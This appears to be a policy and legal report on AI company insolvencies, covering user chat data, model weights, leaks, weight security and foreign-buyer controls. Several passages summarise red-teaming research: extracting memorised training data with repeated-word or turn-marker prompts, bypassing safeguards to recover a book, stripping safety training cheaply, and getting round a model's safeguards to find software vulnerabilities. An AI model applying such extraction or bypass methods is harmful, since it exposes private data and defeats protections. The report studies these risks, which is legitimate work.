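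The states would still have to prove a violation. Under California's consumer privacy law, transferring personal information to a buyer that takes over all or part of a business in bankruptcy generally does not count as a sale if the buyer continues to use the data lawfully. This exception fits Character.AI's claim that the records are moving with a continuing service, but it would not fit a buyer that closed the app and kept the conversations. If the buyer later adopted practices that conflicted with earlier promises, California law could require it to notify users and give them a choice.

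The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires verifiable parental consent before a company collects or discloses personal information from a child under 13. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13, so the states would need to show that the service was directed at younger children or that the company knew it had their data. Texas law also covers teenagers and bars digital services from selling a minor's identifying information without permission from a parent or guardian, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*. The decision to exclude under-18 accounts from the sale greatly weakens both arguments, except for minors whose accounts are still included because they gave a false age.

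### How 23andMe sold its customers' genetic data

23andMe, which analysed customers' DNA from saliva samples, filed for Chapter 11 in Missouri in March 2025. It had genetic and other personal data on more than 15 million people, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Sale of 23andMe's Genetic Data*. Like Character.AI, it argued that its privacy policies already allowed a transfer and that the law did not require an ombudsman. It proposed to hire its own "customer data representative" instead (Bauer 2025, *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*).

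More than 25 states objected that this person would simply "tell this court everything is fine". 23andMe conceded, and the judge approved an agreement for an independent ombudsman who could examine the company's security and handling of genetic data as well as any sale, according to Claims Journal's *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy* (2025). Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, became the ombudsman and produced a report of more than 200 pages, which Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025) discusses.

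The drugmaker Regeneron won the first auction for 23andMe in May 2025 with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. In June more than two dozen states sued to stop 23andMe from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. Texas had also complained that the company was behind on requests to delete data. The judge approved TTAM's purchase later that month, although several states still objected. 23andMe moved the business into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary to TTAM, which helped 23andMe argue that the data was staying with the same business.

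| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Genetic data on about 13 million customers at the time of sale | Chats from over 21 million US accounts, before removal of under-18 accounts |
| Winning bidder | A nonprofit led by the co-founder | A new company with backing from Octave |
| Price | $305 million | $24.7 million in cash, $32 million in all |
| Time from ombudsman order to sale hearing | About seven weeks | Just under three weeks, on the 7 December schedule |
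| Main public undertakings | Keep the existing privacy policy and add further safeguards | Exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 |

TTAM's promises addressed several of the concerns that states later raised about Character.AI. TTAM said it would keep 23andMe's privacy policy and accept additional safeguards, Inc. Russia reports. It promised to let customers delete their data, email them before the deal closed and set up a privacy advisory board. It also agreed not to pass on genetic data in a later bankruptcy or change of control unless the recipient accepted TTAM's privacy policies. These terms did not require each customer's consent, which the states wanted, but they did restrict resale. The states say the proposed Smirks and Pangs contract had no such restriction.

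23andMe's interim chief executive told Congress in June 2025 that about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data since the bankruptcy began. In the Character.AI case, the states want people to have the chance to see and delete their information before any sale, according to WFAE's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data*. Character.AI told users in October that they could already delete their accounts or export their data, but people who had stopped using the service might never see its notices about the sale.

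In a third bankruptcy, that of Spirit Airlines, Google paid $10 million in November 2026 for about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, which it plans to use for product development and AI training. The court allowed the purchase after Google accepted safeguards and agreed to leave out passengers' personal information and sensitive employee data. Character.AI says Smirks and Pangs is not this kind of data buyer. However, Character.AI's chats could be valuable for the same purposes, so a promise not to resell them would not be enough for users who also want to keep them out of new models.

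### Whether a model carries its users' data

Character.AI's later models may reflect users' conversations even if they started from open base models. In 2023, a partner at one of the company's investors praised it for feeding user activity back into its model, according to Futurism. National Law Review reports that the states' October notice alleges Character.AI used sensitive data, including chat content, to train and improve its product. Users in Europe could opt out of having their chats used to train generative AI.

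A model sometimes memorises a passage from these conversations and can reproduce it, although it does not keep them as a searchable archive and most messages leave no recognisable copy in its weights. A person can test for memorisation by entering the beginning of a text and checking whether the model completes it word for word. Someone who doesn't know any of the training data can generate large amounts of text and look for passages that are unusually predictable to the model or match other sources.

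In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce memorised text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1, so the risk varies greatly between systems.

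A famous novel is much easier to extract from a model than a private chat because copies of it appear all over the internet. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Most chats would appear once, but a user who pasted the same description of themselves into dozens of conversations would face a greater risk.

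Fine-tuning can also make a model memorize chats, because developers often use a smaller dataset and may train on it several times. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) recovered examples from the later stages of training by giving models only the markers that normally open a user's turn. Many of the results were close paraphrases, which a search for exact copies would have missed. They studied models with public weights, and Smirks and Pangs would have similar access to Character.AI's models, without the filters and usage limits that outsiders face. None of this research tested Character.AI's models, so it shows that extraction is possible but not that their weights contain private chats.

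The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed whether models contain personal data in *Opinion 28/2024*, published in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data from it or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer therefore cannot call a model anonymous just because its weights are numbers.

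Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view five months earlier, arguing in a discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data because it breaks text into fragments and learns relationships between them. That describes most of what a model learns but does not account well for memorised passages, so the Board's case-by-case test fits the extraction research better.

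The opinion also covers models that pass from one company to another. If the original developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remains in it, the new company should make an appropriate check of how the model was developed before using it. If the model is anonymous, EU data protection law does not apply to its later operation. Smirks and Pangs would therefore have reason to test the models for memorised chats before offering them to European users. The opinion guides regulators and does not bind courts, but a regulator that finds unlawful training can order a company to delete the model.

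California amended its privacy law in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. The Bankruptcy Code has no such wording, so a judge would have to decide whether text that might be extracted from a model's weights would lead to a person being contacted or identified, and whether selling the weights counts as selling that information. An objector who could produce a real user's name and chat from the model would have a much stronger case than one who relied on general research.

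### Orders to delete models

A regulator does not always need to prove that a model contains personal data. The FTC has required companies to destroy models because they were built with data the companies should not have collected or used. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any models it had built with data its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent.

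In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which was in Chapter 11, also agreed with the FTC to delete facial recognition images and any models developed from them, subject to the bankruptcy court's approval. All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide how far the FTC's power extends if a company resists.

A similar order could apply to Character.AI's models. Kentucky alleges that the company did not disclose that it was using children's data to train its model, according to Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*. Withholding under-18 accounts from Smirks and Pangs does not resolve that complaint, because removing a child's chat from the database does not change a model already trained on it.

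Smirks and Pangs could replace a fine-tuned model fairly cheaply by downloading the open base model again and training it only on adults' chats. Replacing the models that Character.AI trained from scratch would cost far more, but Character.AI may no longer need them. Enforcing a deletion order would be harder, since a regulator could not easily check that the weights had been erased. If Google received Character.AI's weights under its 2024 licence, an order against Character.AI or Smirks and Pangs would not by itself require Google to delete them.

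## Coqui's public release and the leaks at Meta and Mistral

A regulator can order a company to delete a model, but the order has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Coqui, a small speech-technology company, published its best model, and people were still building on it in 2026, two years after the company closed.

Four former Mozilla employees founded Coqui in 2021 after Mozilla stopped developing speech-recognition software. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Conversational AI Startup Coqui Shuts Down*, the company raised $3.3 million in March 2023 and released a model, XTTS, that September. XTTS reads text aloud in 13 languages and can imitate a person's voice from a recording. The download page for the next version, Coqui's *XTTS-v2* (2023), dates from 31 October. Six weeks later Coqui switched off its paid service, after giving customers 14 days'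 notice, and on 3 January 2024 it announced that it was closing.

Coqui co-founder Eren Gölge said the models would stay on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. Coqui had published XTTS before it closed, so it only had to leave the files in place. Both sites host public files for free, so keeping the model available did not depend on anyone paying Coqui's server bills.

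### Who can sell a commercial licence

Coqui's Public Model License allows only non-commercial use of XTTS and the speech it produces. A business may test XTTS but may not put it in a product or train another model for commercial use with it. Users cannot transfer their permission to anyone else.

While Coqui was operating, this restriction supported its business. According to mrfakename in *License*, when a user asked for a more permissive licence, the company said it had no such plans and suggested buying a commercial licence or using its paid service. After Coqui announced its closure, mrfakename asked again, but XTTS-v2 still has the original licence. In *license for commerce*, another user, lyangas, reported writing to Coqui's licensing address and getting no reply. In *Is XTTS absolutely dead?*, a third user, juang3d, asked who was now responsible for the licence.

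The commercial rights still belong to Coqui or to whoever acquired them from it, but no new owner has come forward, so businesses have no obvious way to buy a commercial license for XTTS.

The non-commercial limit also may not be enforceable. Coqui wrote its terms as a copyright and patent licence, and copyright may not cover weights at all. If it doesn't, people who accepted the terms when they downloaded XTTS might still have a contract with Coqui, but someone who got the file elsewhere might not. The licence also gives violators 30 days to comply after they receive written notice, and that period doesn't start if nobody is left to send the notice. A business that ignored the limit might hear nothing for years, until someone bought Coqui's rights and demanded payment.

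### Who maintains the model now

Idiap, a Swiss research institute, maintains a copy of Coqui's software called *coqui-ai-TTS*. It still loads XTTS-v2 with a few lines of code and works with recent versions of Python. The Arch User Repository's *coqui-tts* (2024), a package that installs Idiap's version on Linux computers, received an update in July 2026. The code has a separate licence that permits commercial use, but Idiap cannot extend that permission to the XTTS weights.

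Nobody seems to be improving the original weights. As of March 2026, the main 1.87-gigabyte file in Coqui's *XTTS-v2* had not changed for about two years. Users have complained that the model sometimes adds nonsense words or extra syllables, and anyone who wants to fix this has to train the model further.

Many people have adapted XTTS. tts-hub's *XTTS-v2*, another copy of the model, lists 75 fine-tuned versions. One of them, which Ranjbar Kalahroodi describes in *ParsVoice-XTTS*, generates Persian speech and grew out of a master's thesis at the University of Tehran. Replicate's *2025 fork of closed Coqui XTTS-v2* shows that another developer has put a faster version on a commercial hosting service. Charging to run XTTS may conflict with Coqui's licence, which rules out direct or indirect payment.

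Some developers have tried to preserve Coqui's terms. Vokra, a software project for running speech models, converted XTTS-v2 to its own file format and tells users that it cannot waive the non-commercial limit. Its program will not load the model unless the user sets an option for research, but anyone can avoid this check by using different software.

### How Embodied kept Moxie working without publishing a model

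Embodied released software instead of weights when it closed. Its $800 robot, Moxie, talked with children, and some parents used it to help autistic children practise social skills. In December 2024 Embodied told owners that it was shutting down and that their robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie depended on language models that ran on remote servers. So did KidFilter, the software that checked whether conversations were suitable for children, as HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* explains.

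Embodied's technical chief created OpenMoxie, a free program that replaces the company's servers with one that owners run at home. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners to install a final update before its servers closed, no later than 30 January 2025. The company offered no technical support and made owners responsible for using the program lawfully.

The setup instructions for OpenMoxie involve an OpenAI account, so the robot's conversations now depend on another company's model. Embodied's letter does not mention a replacement for KidFilter, so parents who kept the robot became responsible for making sure it was safe for their child.

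This approach did less for outside developers than Coqui's, because it gave them no new model. It also left Embodied with more to sell. The company was still looking for a new owner for Moxie when it released OpenMoxie, and one relaunched the robot in 2025. Inc. Russia reports that the new owner later closed too and advised customers to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie.

### When a company in debt may give its weights away

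Open release can help users and researchers, but it usually costs creditors money. Few buyers will pay much for a file their competitors can download, and publication ends any trade secret in the weights. A non-commercial licence like Coqui's preserves some value because the owner can still sell commercial rights, though the buyer's competitors could study the model.

A solvent company can generally publish a model it owns outright. Once it owes more than it can pay, creditors may be able to challenge the release. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee undo a transfer made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value. The trustee does not have to prove that the company meant to harm anyone. State laws often extend this period to four years. A free public licence brings in no money, so it could meet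 this test, although the company might argue that it gained something else, such as an end to its storage costs.

The usual remedy is to recover the property or its value from whoever received it. A trustee could do this with a building that a company gave to its founder's brother, but not with weights that thousands of anonymous people downloaded. The trustee would more likely pursue the directors who approved the release. In Gheewalla (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for breach of duty.

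Suppose a developer has debts of $10 million and a firm offer of $2 million for its weights. It publishes them instead, and the bidder withdraws. The trustee can point to a $2 million loss, and the directors would have to explain why they gave the model away. If they had offered the weights for sale for three months and received no bids, the trustee would find it much harder to show that the release cost creditors anything. Directors who want to publish a model should seek bids first and keep a record of the result.

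A lender with a lien on the weights could object even earlier, because publication would destroy much of the value of its collateral. After a bankruptcy filing, the company would also need the court's permission, which a judge might give if the creditors agreed or the model had no market value. Even with permission from the creditors and the court, the company could not lawfully publish a fine-tuned model in breach of the base model's licence.

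### How LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked

None of these legal limits prevents a leak, because the leaker doesn't ask anyone for permission. Two well-known leaks of language models began with people outside the developers who were allowed to use the weights.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leak apparently came from someone with approved access. The files spread by BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent copyright notices about some copies, but others continued to circulate. By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran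 the smallest version on a laptop.

In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have made this decision easier, but Meta already had a long record of publishing its research, so it might have done the same without the leak.

The Mistral leak began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral AI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify a copy. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face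 remove the model, and Mensch suggested that the uploader credit the company. Other users soon converted the compressed weights back to a format suitable for further training and combined them with other models.

Neither company was short of money when its model leaked. Meta made a profit of about $39 billion in 2023, and Mistral had raised €385 million the month before its leak. The two cases are therefore not evidence about whether financial trouble makes leaks more likely. They show that a developer with good security can lose control of its weights through a customer or researcher, and that wealth does not help much afterwards. Mistral's watermark may have helped it trace the leak but did not prevent it.

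The risk of a leak continues after a developer fails. A hospital or bank that runs a licensed model on its own computers still has the weights when the developer closes, and its employees can still copy them. The developer may have nobody left to check on licensees, send takedown notices or sue.

### How financial trouble could weaken security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that protect model weights. It also defines five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should usually be able to stop.

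| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable institutions, mainly state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those institutions |

RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights. Skilled staff have to maintain these measures continually by installing security updates, investigating alerts and closing the accounts of people who leave. A developer could therefore meet level 3 in January, lay off its security team in March and fall well below that level by summer, even if it changed none of its equipment.

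Insiders may also become a greater threat. An engineer who expects to lose their job and their unpaid wages has more reason to copy the weights, whether to sell them, use them at a new company or save years of work from deletion. The wish to save their work can motivate even people who would never steal for money.

Unpaid cloud bills are more likely to get a model deleted than leaked. But if the developer owns its equipment, the weights could leak when someone sells it without erasing the drives. NCIX, a Canadian computer retailer, went bankrupt in 2017. The following year a security consultant, Travis Doering, found its old servers for sale online with unencrypted customer records still on them.

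Buying a failed company's web domain can also give an outsider access to its online accounts. In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey, of the security firm Truffle Security, described how he bought the expired domain of a failed start-up and recreated its former employees' email accounts. He could then sign in to several online services the company had used, including Slack and ChatGPT. He did not obtain any model weights, but a start-up that kept its weights or passwords in such a service could lose them to anyone who bought the domain.

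Encryption protects model weights well only if someone manages the keys. A company may lose its model if the only engineer with the key leaves, and it may lose track of who can open the file if it gives the key to several colleagues, a lender and a possible buyer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers assign clear responsibility for deactivating an AI system. A trustee who takes over a developer would need similarly clear information about its weights, including a list of every copy and the people with access.

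Partners' copies are harder to control. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers of advanced models to deal carefully with partners that have access to the weights. A developer can write security duties and a right of inspection into its licences, but it cannot carry out inspections once it has no staff. A buyer of the developer's assets could take over those rights if the contracts allow it.

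Financial trouble can also reduce some risks. A company that shuts down its service no longer has to protect servers that thousands of customers use. It could erase its spare copies of the weights and keep one encrypted drive in a safe, which would be much harder to attack than a working system. This costs little, but someone has to do it before the last people who know where the copies are leave the company.

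The evidence for a higher risk of leaks is indirect. LLaMA and Miqu show that authorised users can leak weights, and the NCIX servers and Ayrey's experiment show that failed companies can leave sensitive material exposed, but none of these cases involved an insolvent developer losing its model. A leak may also stay hidden, because a thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to publish it, and a company without security staff may never notice the theft.

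### Why nobody can recall the copies

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, limit the number of requests, filter dangerous answers or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these options for any copy that someone else downloads. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan for responding to dangerous models because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable.

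If someone used Coqui's paid service to imitate a relative's voice in a fraud, Coqui could close the account. But a fraudster with the XTTS weights can imitate the voice on a private computer, and a non-commercial licence is unlikely to discourage them. Hugging Face could remove Coqui's download page, but existing copies would remain on other sites and people's drives.

Finding the copies also becomes harder over time. Vokra's version of XTTS-v2 is in a different format, and fine-tuned versions have different weights, so a search for files identical to Coqui's original would miss them. Vokra states where its weights came from, but another developer could rename the model and omit its source. A court cannot enforce an order against downloaders whom nobody can identify.

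Later users can also remove safety training. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 in computing costs. Tests of the original model therefore do not show how altered versions will behave.

Before a planned release, the developer can remove the model's safety training, test what the model can then do, and decide not to publish if the results are alarming. A leak takes away that choice, and after a bankruptcy the company may have no staff left to run the tests or warn anyone about what the model can do.

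## TuSimple, A123 and the controls on foreign buyers

A company that sells its technology can choose the buyer, unlike one whose model leaks, and a government can sometimes block the sale. Most US rules that allow this apply only to foreign buyers. The main reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government agencies. It examines foreign purchases of US businesses for national security risks and can agree on conditions with the parties. If conditions would not be enough, the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell the business.

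### What TuSimple shared with Chinese companies

TuSimple, a San Diego company, developed software for self-driving trucks. Two Chinese entrepreneurs founded it with money from a Chinese investor, and it went public in 2021 at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025). One of its trucks drove 80 miles in Arizona without a human driver.

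CFIUS looked into a large 2017 investment in TuSimple by Charles Chao, chief executive of the Chinese internet company Sina. In February 2022 it concluded that the investment posed no national security threat, and TuSimple signed a National Security Agreement that limited outsiders' access to some of its data, according to The China Project's *Self-driving trucks with Chinese ties face a long road ahead* (2023). Transport Topics' *TuSimple Says It Didn’t Share Tech With China-Linked Hydron* describes the outcome as a settlement in which TuSimple removed Chinese executives from its board and accepted some government oversight. TuSimple also set up a security committee to keep technology it had created in the United States away from its Chinese operations.

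TuSimple's co-founder Mo Chen had meanwhile started Hydron, a maker of hydrogen-powered trucks that shared an office with TuSimple's Chinese branch. TuSimple admitted that its employees had spent paid hours working for Hydron in 2021 and had given it confidential information. In late 2022 the board fired the other co-founder, Xiaodi Hou, and accused him of not being transparent about Hydron. In FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation*, the company defended itself by saying that Hydron had received the same type of information as other truck makers. A spokeswoman said that nobody could use the information to replicate TuSimple's self-driving software.

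The Wall Street Journal made a more serious allegation in 2025, after obtaining hundreds of pages of company correspondence. *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China* summarises its findings. TuSimple had negotiated a 2021 deal for Hydron to develop self-driving trucks with Foton, a subsidiary of the state-owned BAIC Group that had an agreement with a Chinese military university. TuSimple sent its partners technical instructions covering servers, brakes, sensors, steering, power supply and chips, and the Journal reported that transfers continued after the February 2022 agreement. These instructions would help a truck maker build a vehicle for the self-driving system, but would not be enough to make the vehicle drive itself.

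It is unclear whether these transfers broke the agreement. TuSimple paid $6 million in a settlement over its compliance, but the public does not know what it had done wrong. US senator Josh Hawley asked the attorney general what the violations were, which activities the agreement covered, and whether TuSimple had given protected information to Hydron, Foton or BAIC (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations*). His letter called for an investigation and is not evidence that TuSimple broke the law.

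By early 2024 TuSimple had closed its US operations, auctioned its trucks and left the Nasdaq. Its leaders also moved hundreds of millions of dollars that the company had raised in the United States, according to OODA Loop's *The Self-Driving Truck Startup That Siphoned Trade Secrets to Chinese Companies*, which relays the Journal's account. In December 2024 the company renamed itself CreateAI and turned to animation and video games, mainly in China. Hou started another self-driving truck company, Bot Auto, in Texas with former TuSimple employees.

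TuSimple shows how little a security agreement can achieve if a company's own leaders have reasons to share its technology. CFIUS had to rely largely on TuSimple to police its own staff. The $6 million settlement was less than a thousandth of the company's value when it went public, and the government had less to inspect once TuSimple had left the country. TuSimple still had plenty of cash when it closed its US business, and nobody bought it, so the case doesn't show what happens when a desperate company sells to a foreign bidder.

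### How A123's sale to a Chinese buyer passed review

A123 Systems made lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, partly with US government money, and filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2012. Johnson Controls, an American car-parts maker, made an opening offer of $125 million for A123's automotive business. Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts group, won the auction with nearly $257 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

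Some members of Congress warned that the sale would transfer sensitive technology to China, since A123 also supplied the US military. The company therefore sold its government business separately to Navitas Systems, an American company, for $2.25 million. According to National Law Review's *Chinese Auto Parts Maker Buys A123 Systems*, Navitas received a site in Ann Arbor with its employees, 11 more engineers, the unit's patents and its government contracts. CFIUS then cleared Wanxiang's purchase in January 2013.

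Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Clearance of Controversial Transaction Demonstrates Focus on National Security, Not Politics* says the parties most likely split off the government business to make clearance easier, though it is unclear whether officials had suggested this. The split cost the creditors very little, because the government business sold for less than 1% of what Wanxiang paid. The split was also incomplete, because Navitas would buy battery cells from A123's former factories, which now belonged to Wanxiang. One member of Congress doubted that Navitas could make military batteries without Wanxiang's help.

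An AI developer could not easily divide its assets in the same way. A123's military work had its own building, staff and patents, but a general-purpose model uses the same weights to write a shopping app and to look for weaknesses in a power company's software. The seller could train a less capable version for the foreign buyer, though a later owner might be able to restore some of the removed capabilities. The seller could also keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which would protect them but be worth less to a buyer who wanted control.

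### How the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares

The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led to a sale of shares in Anthropic, a leading AI developer that was itself healthy. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2024, the Delaware bankruptcy court approved FTX's plan to sell its stake, then about 7.8% of the company, according to ABI.

FTX agreed to sell most of its stake in Anthropic for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which agreed to pay nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. ATIC is associated with Mubadala, an investment fund with ties to the Abu Dhabi government. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity.

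Saudi investors were reportedly not allowed to take part. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* says Anthropic's founders mostly stayed out of the discussions but had a right to vet potential investors. It says they objected to Saudi Arabia because of national security, the country's relations with China and its human rights record. Abu Dhabi's fund remained under consideration, although American officials had also worried about the Emirates' technology ties with China.

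The creditors still did well, because the shares were worth far more than FTX had paid and enough other investors wanted them. The sale did not give anyone a copy of Anthropic's weights, and the shares reportedly had no voting rights. If Anthropic itself had gone bankrupt, its weights would have belonged to the estate, and the founders could not have used a right to vet shareholders to block a court sale of the company's assets.

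### How CFIUS review fits a bankruptcy timetable

A bankruptcy judge's approval does not replace CFIUS clearance. When Congress expanded the committee's powers in 2018, it required the rules to make clear that they cover purchases arising from a bankruptcy or a default on debt. The normal process now has several stages:

1. The buyer and seller submit a notice describing the deal and the buyer's owners.
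2. CFIUS has up to 45 days to review it.
3. If concerns remain, it can investigate for another 45 days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

The parties can instead file a shorter declaration. CFIUS assesses it within 30 days but may then ask for the full notice. A123 went through an older version of this process, with a 30-day review and a 45-day investigation. The judge approved the sale in December, while the review was under way, and the company waited about seven more weeks for clearance. Johnson Controls said it was still interested in case the government rejected Wanxiang, according to S&P Global.

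Character.AI's case shows why a failing AI company might avoid a foreign bidder. It had planned only eight weeks between filing for bankruptcy and the hearing on its asset sales. At the rate it was losing money before it filed, a 90-day review of a foreign bid would have used up $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the winning cash bid for its platform. Its costs presumably fell after most of its staff moved to Disney, but a foreign buyer would still have needed to offer more than an American one or pay the company's bills during the review.

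Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. They are mandatory mainly when a foreign government would gain a large interest in a sensitive business, or when the business makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the buyer. Export controls on model weights can therefore determine whether the parties have to notify CFIUS.

CFIUS can examine a completed deal even if nobody filed a notice. The Chinese games company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without notifying CFIUS, and in 2019 the committee told it to sell the app because of concerns about users' personal data. Reuters reported that engineers in Beijing had access to the database before then. An order to sell an AI developer could likewise come after the buyer had copied the weights.

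### Which deals escape review

CFIUS has no power over a purchase by an American company with American owners, even if the buyer has no security staff. It is therefore important to know who owns the buyer, but Character.AI's buyer at first kept its backer secret.

A non-exclusive licence usually falls outside CFIUS review as well, because the foreign licensee does not take control of a US business. An early version of the 2018 law would have covered some arrangements in which an American company supplied technology to a foreign one, but Congress dropped that provision and relied on export controls instead. A foreign company could therefore make a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection and argue that it had only bought a licence and recruited some engineers. CFIUS might disagree if the deal transferred a whole working business, which is how the UK's competition authority saw the Inflection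 deal.

It is less clear whether the rules would apply if a foreign buyer bought only a file of weights from a liquidator. They cover asset purchases if the assets make up a US business, as a factory with customers and contracts clearly would. A file without staff or users might not, even if it were the company's most dangerous asset.

Small investments can also fall outside the rules. In a business with sensitive technology, CFIUS can review a foreign investor's minority stake if it comes with a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to private technical information. A foreign investor would normally not need clearance to buy non-voting shares that come with none of these. The FTX shares seem to have been of this kind.

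The United Kingdom has wider powers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review purchases of assets, including software and other intellectual property, by British as well as foreign buyers. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Beijing company. The United States has no equivalent review of ordinary licences, so it relies on export controls.

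### Export controls on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls on model weights in January 2025. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says they cover certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose weights the developer has not published. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the conditions.

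A company would need a licence to send such weights abroad, with few exceptions. BIS expected to approve exports to 18 allied destinations and to refuse most others, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American-controlled chips. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that even a transfer between two Chinese companies inside China could need an American licence. So in theory the rule could have applied to the liquidation of a developer that had never operated in the United States.

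In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule on chips formally removed the classification for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule also removed the provision on weights trained abroad.

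Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person received either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

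On 26 June the government exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

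The department's legal authority remains uncertain. Mayer Brown calls treating a model as a controlled item novel, and notes that BIS had previously advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts that a customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case when access returned, so there was no ruling. The government would have a stronger case against a foreign sale of weights than it had against ordinary use of Fable 5, because the seller would be handing over a file. It would still have to show that weights count as technology under the export rules.

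These controls would affect different deals in different ways:

| Deal | CFIUS review | January 2025 rule, for a covered model | Order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American buyer keeps the weights in the US | None | Generally no licence | Licence if foreign staff get access |
| Foreign company buys the developer | Yes | Licence before weights go abroad, likely refusal outside 18 destinations | Licence before any foreign person gets access |
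| Foreign company takes a non-exclusive licence and a copy | Usually none | As above | As above |
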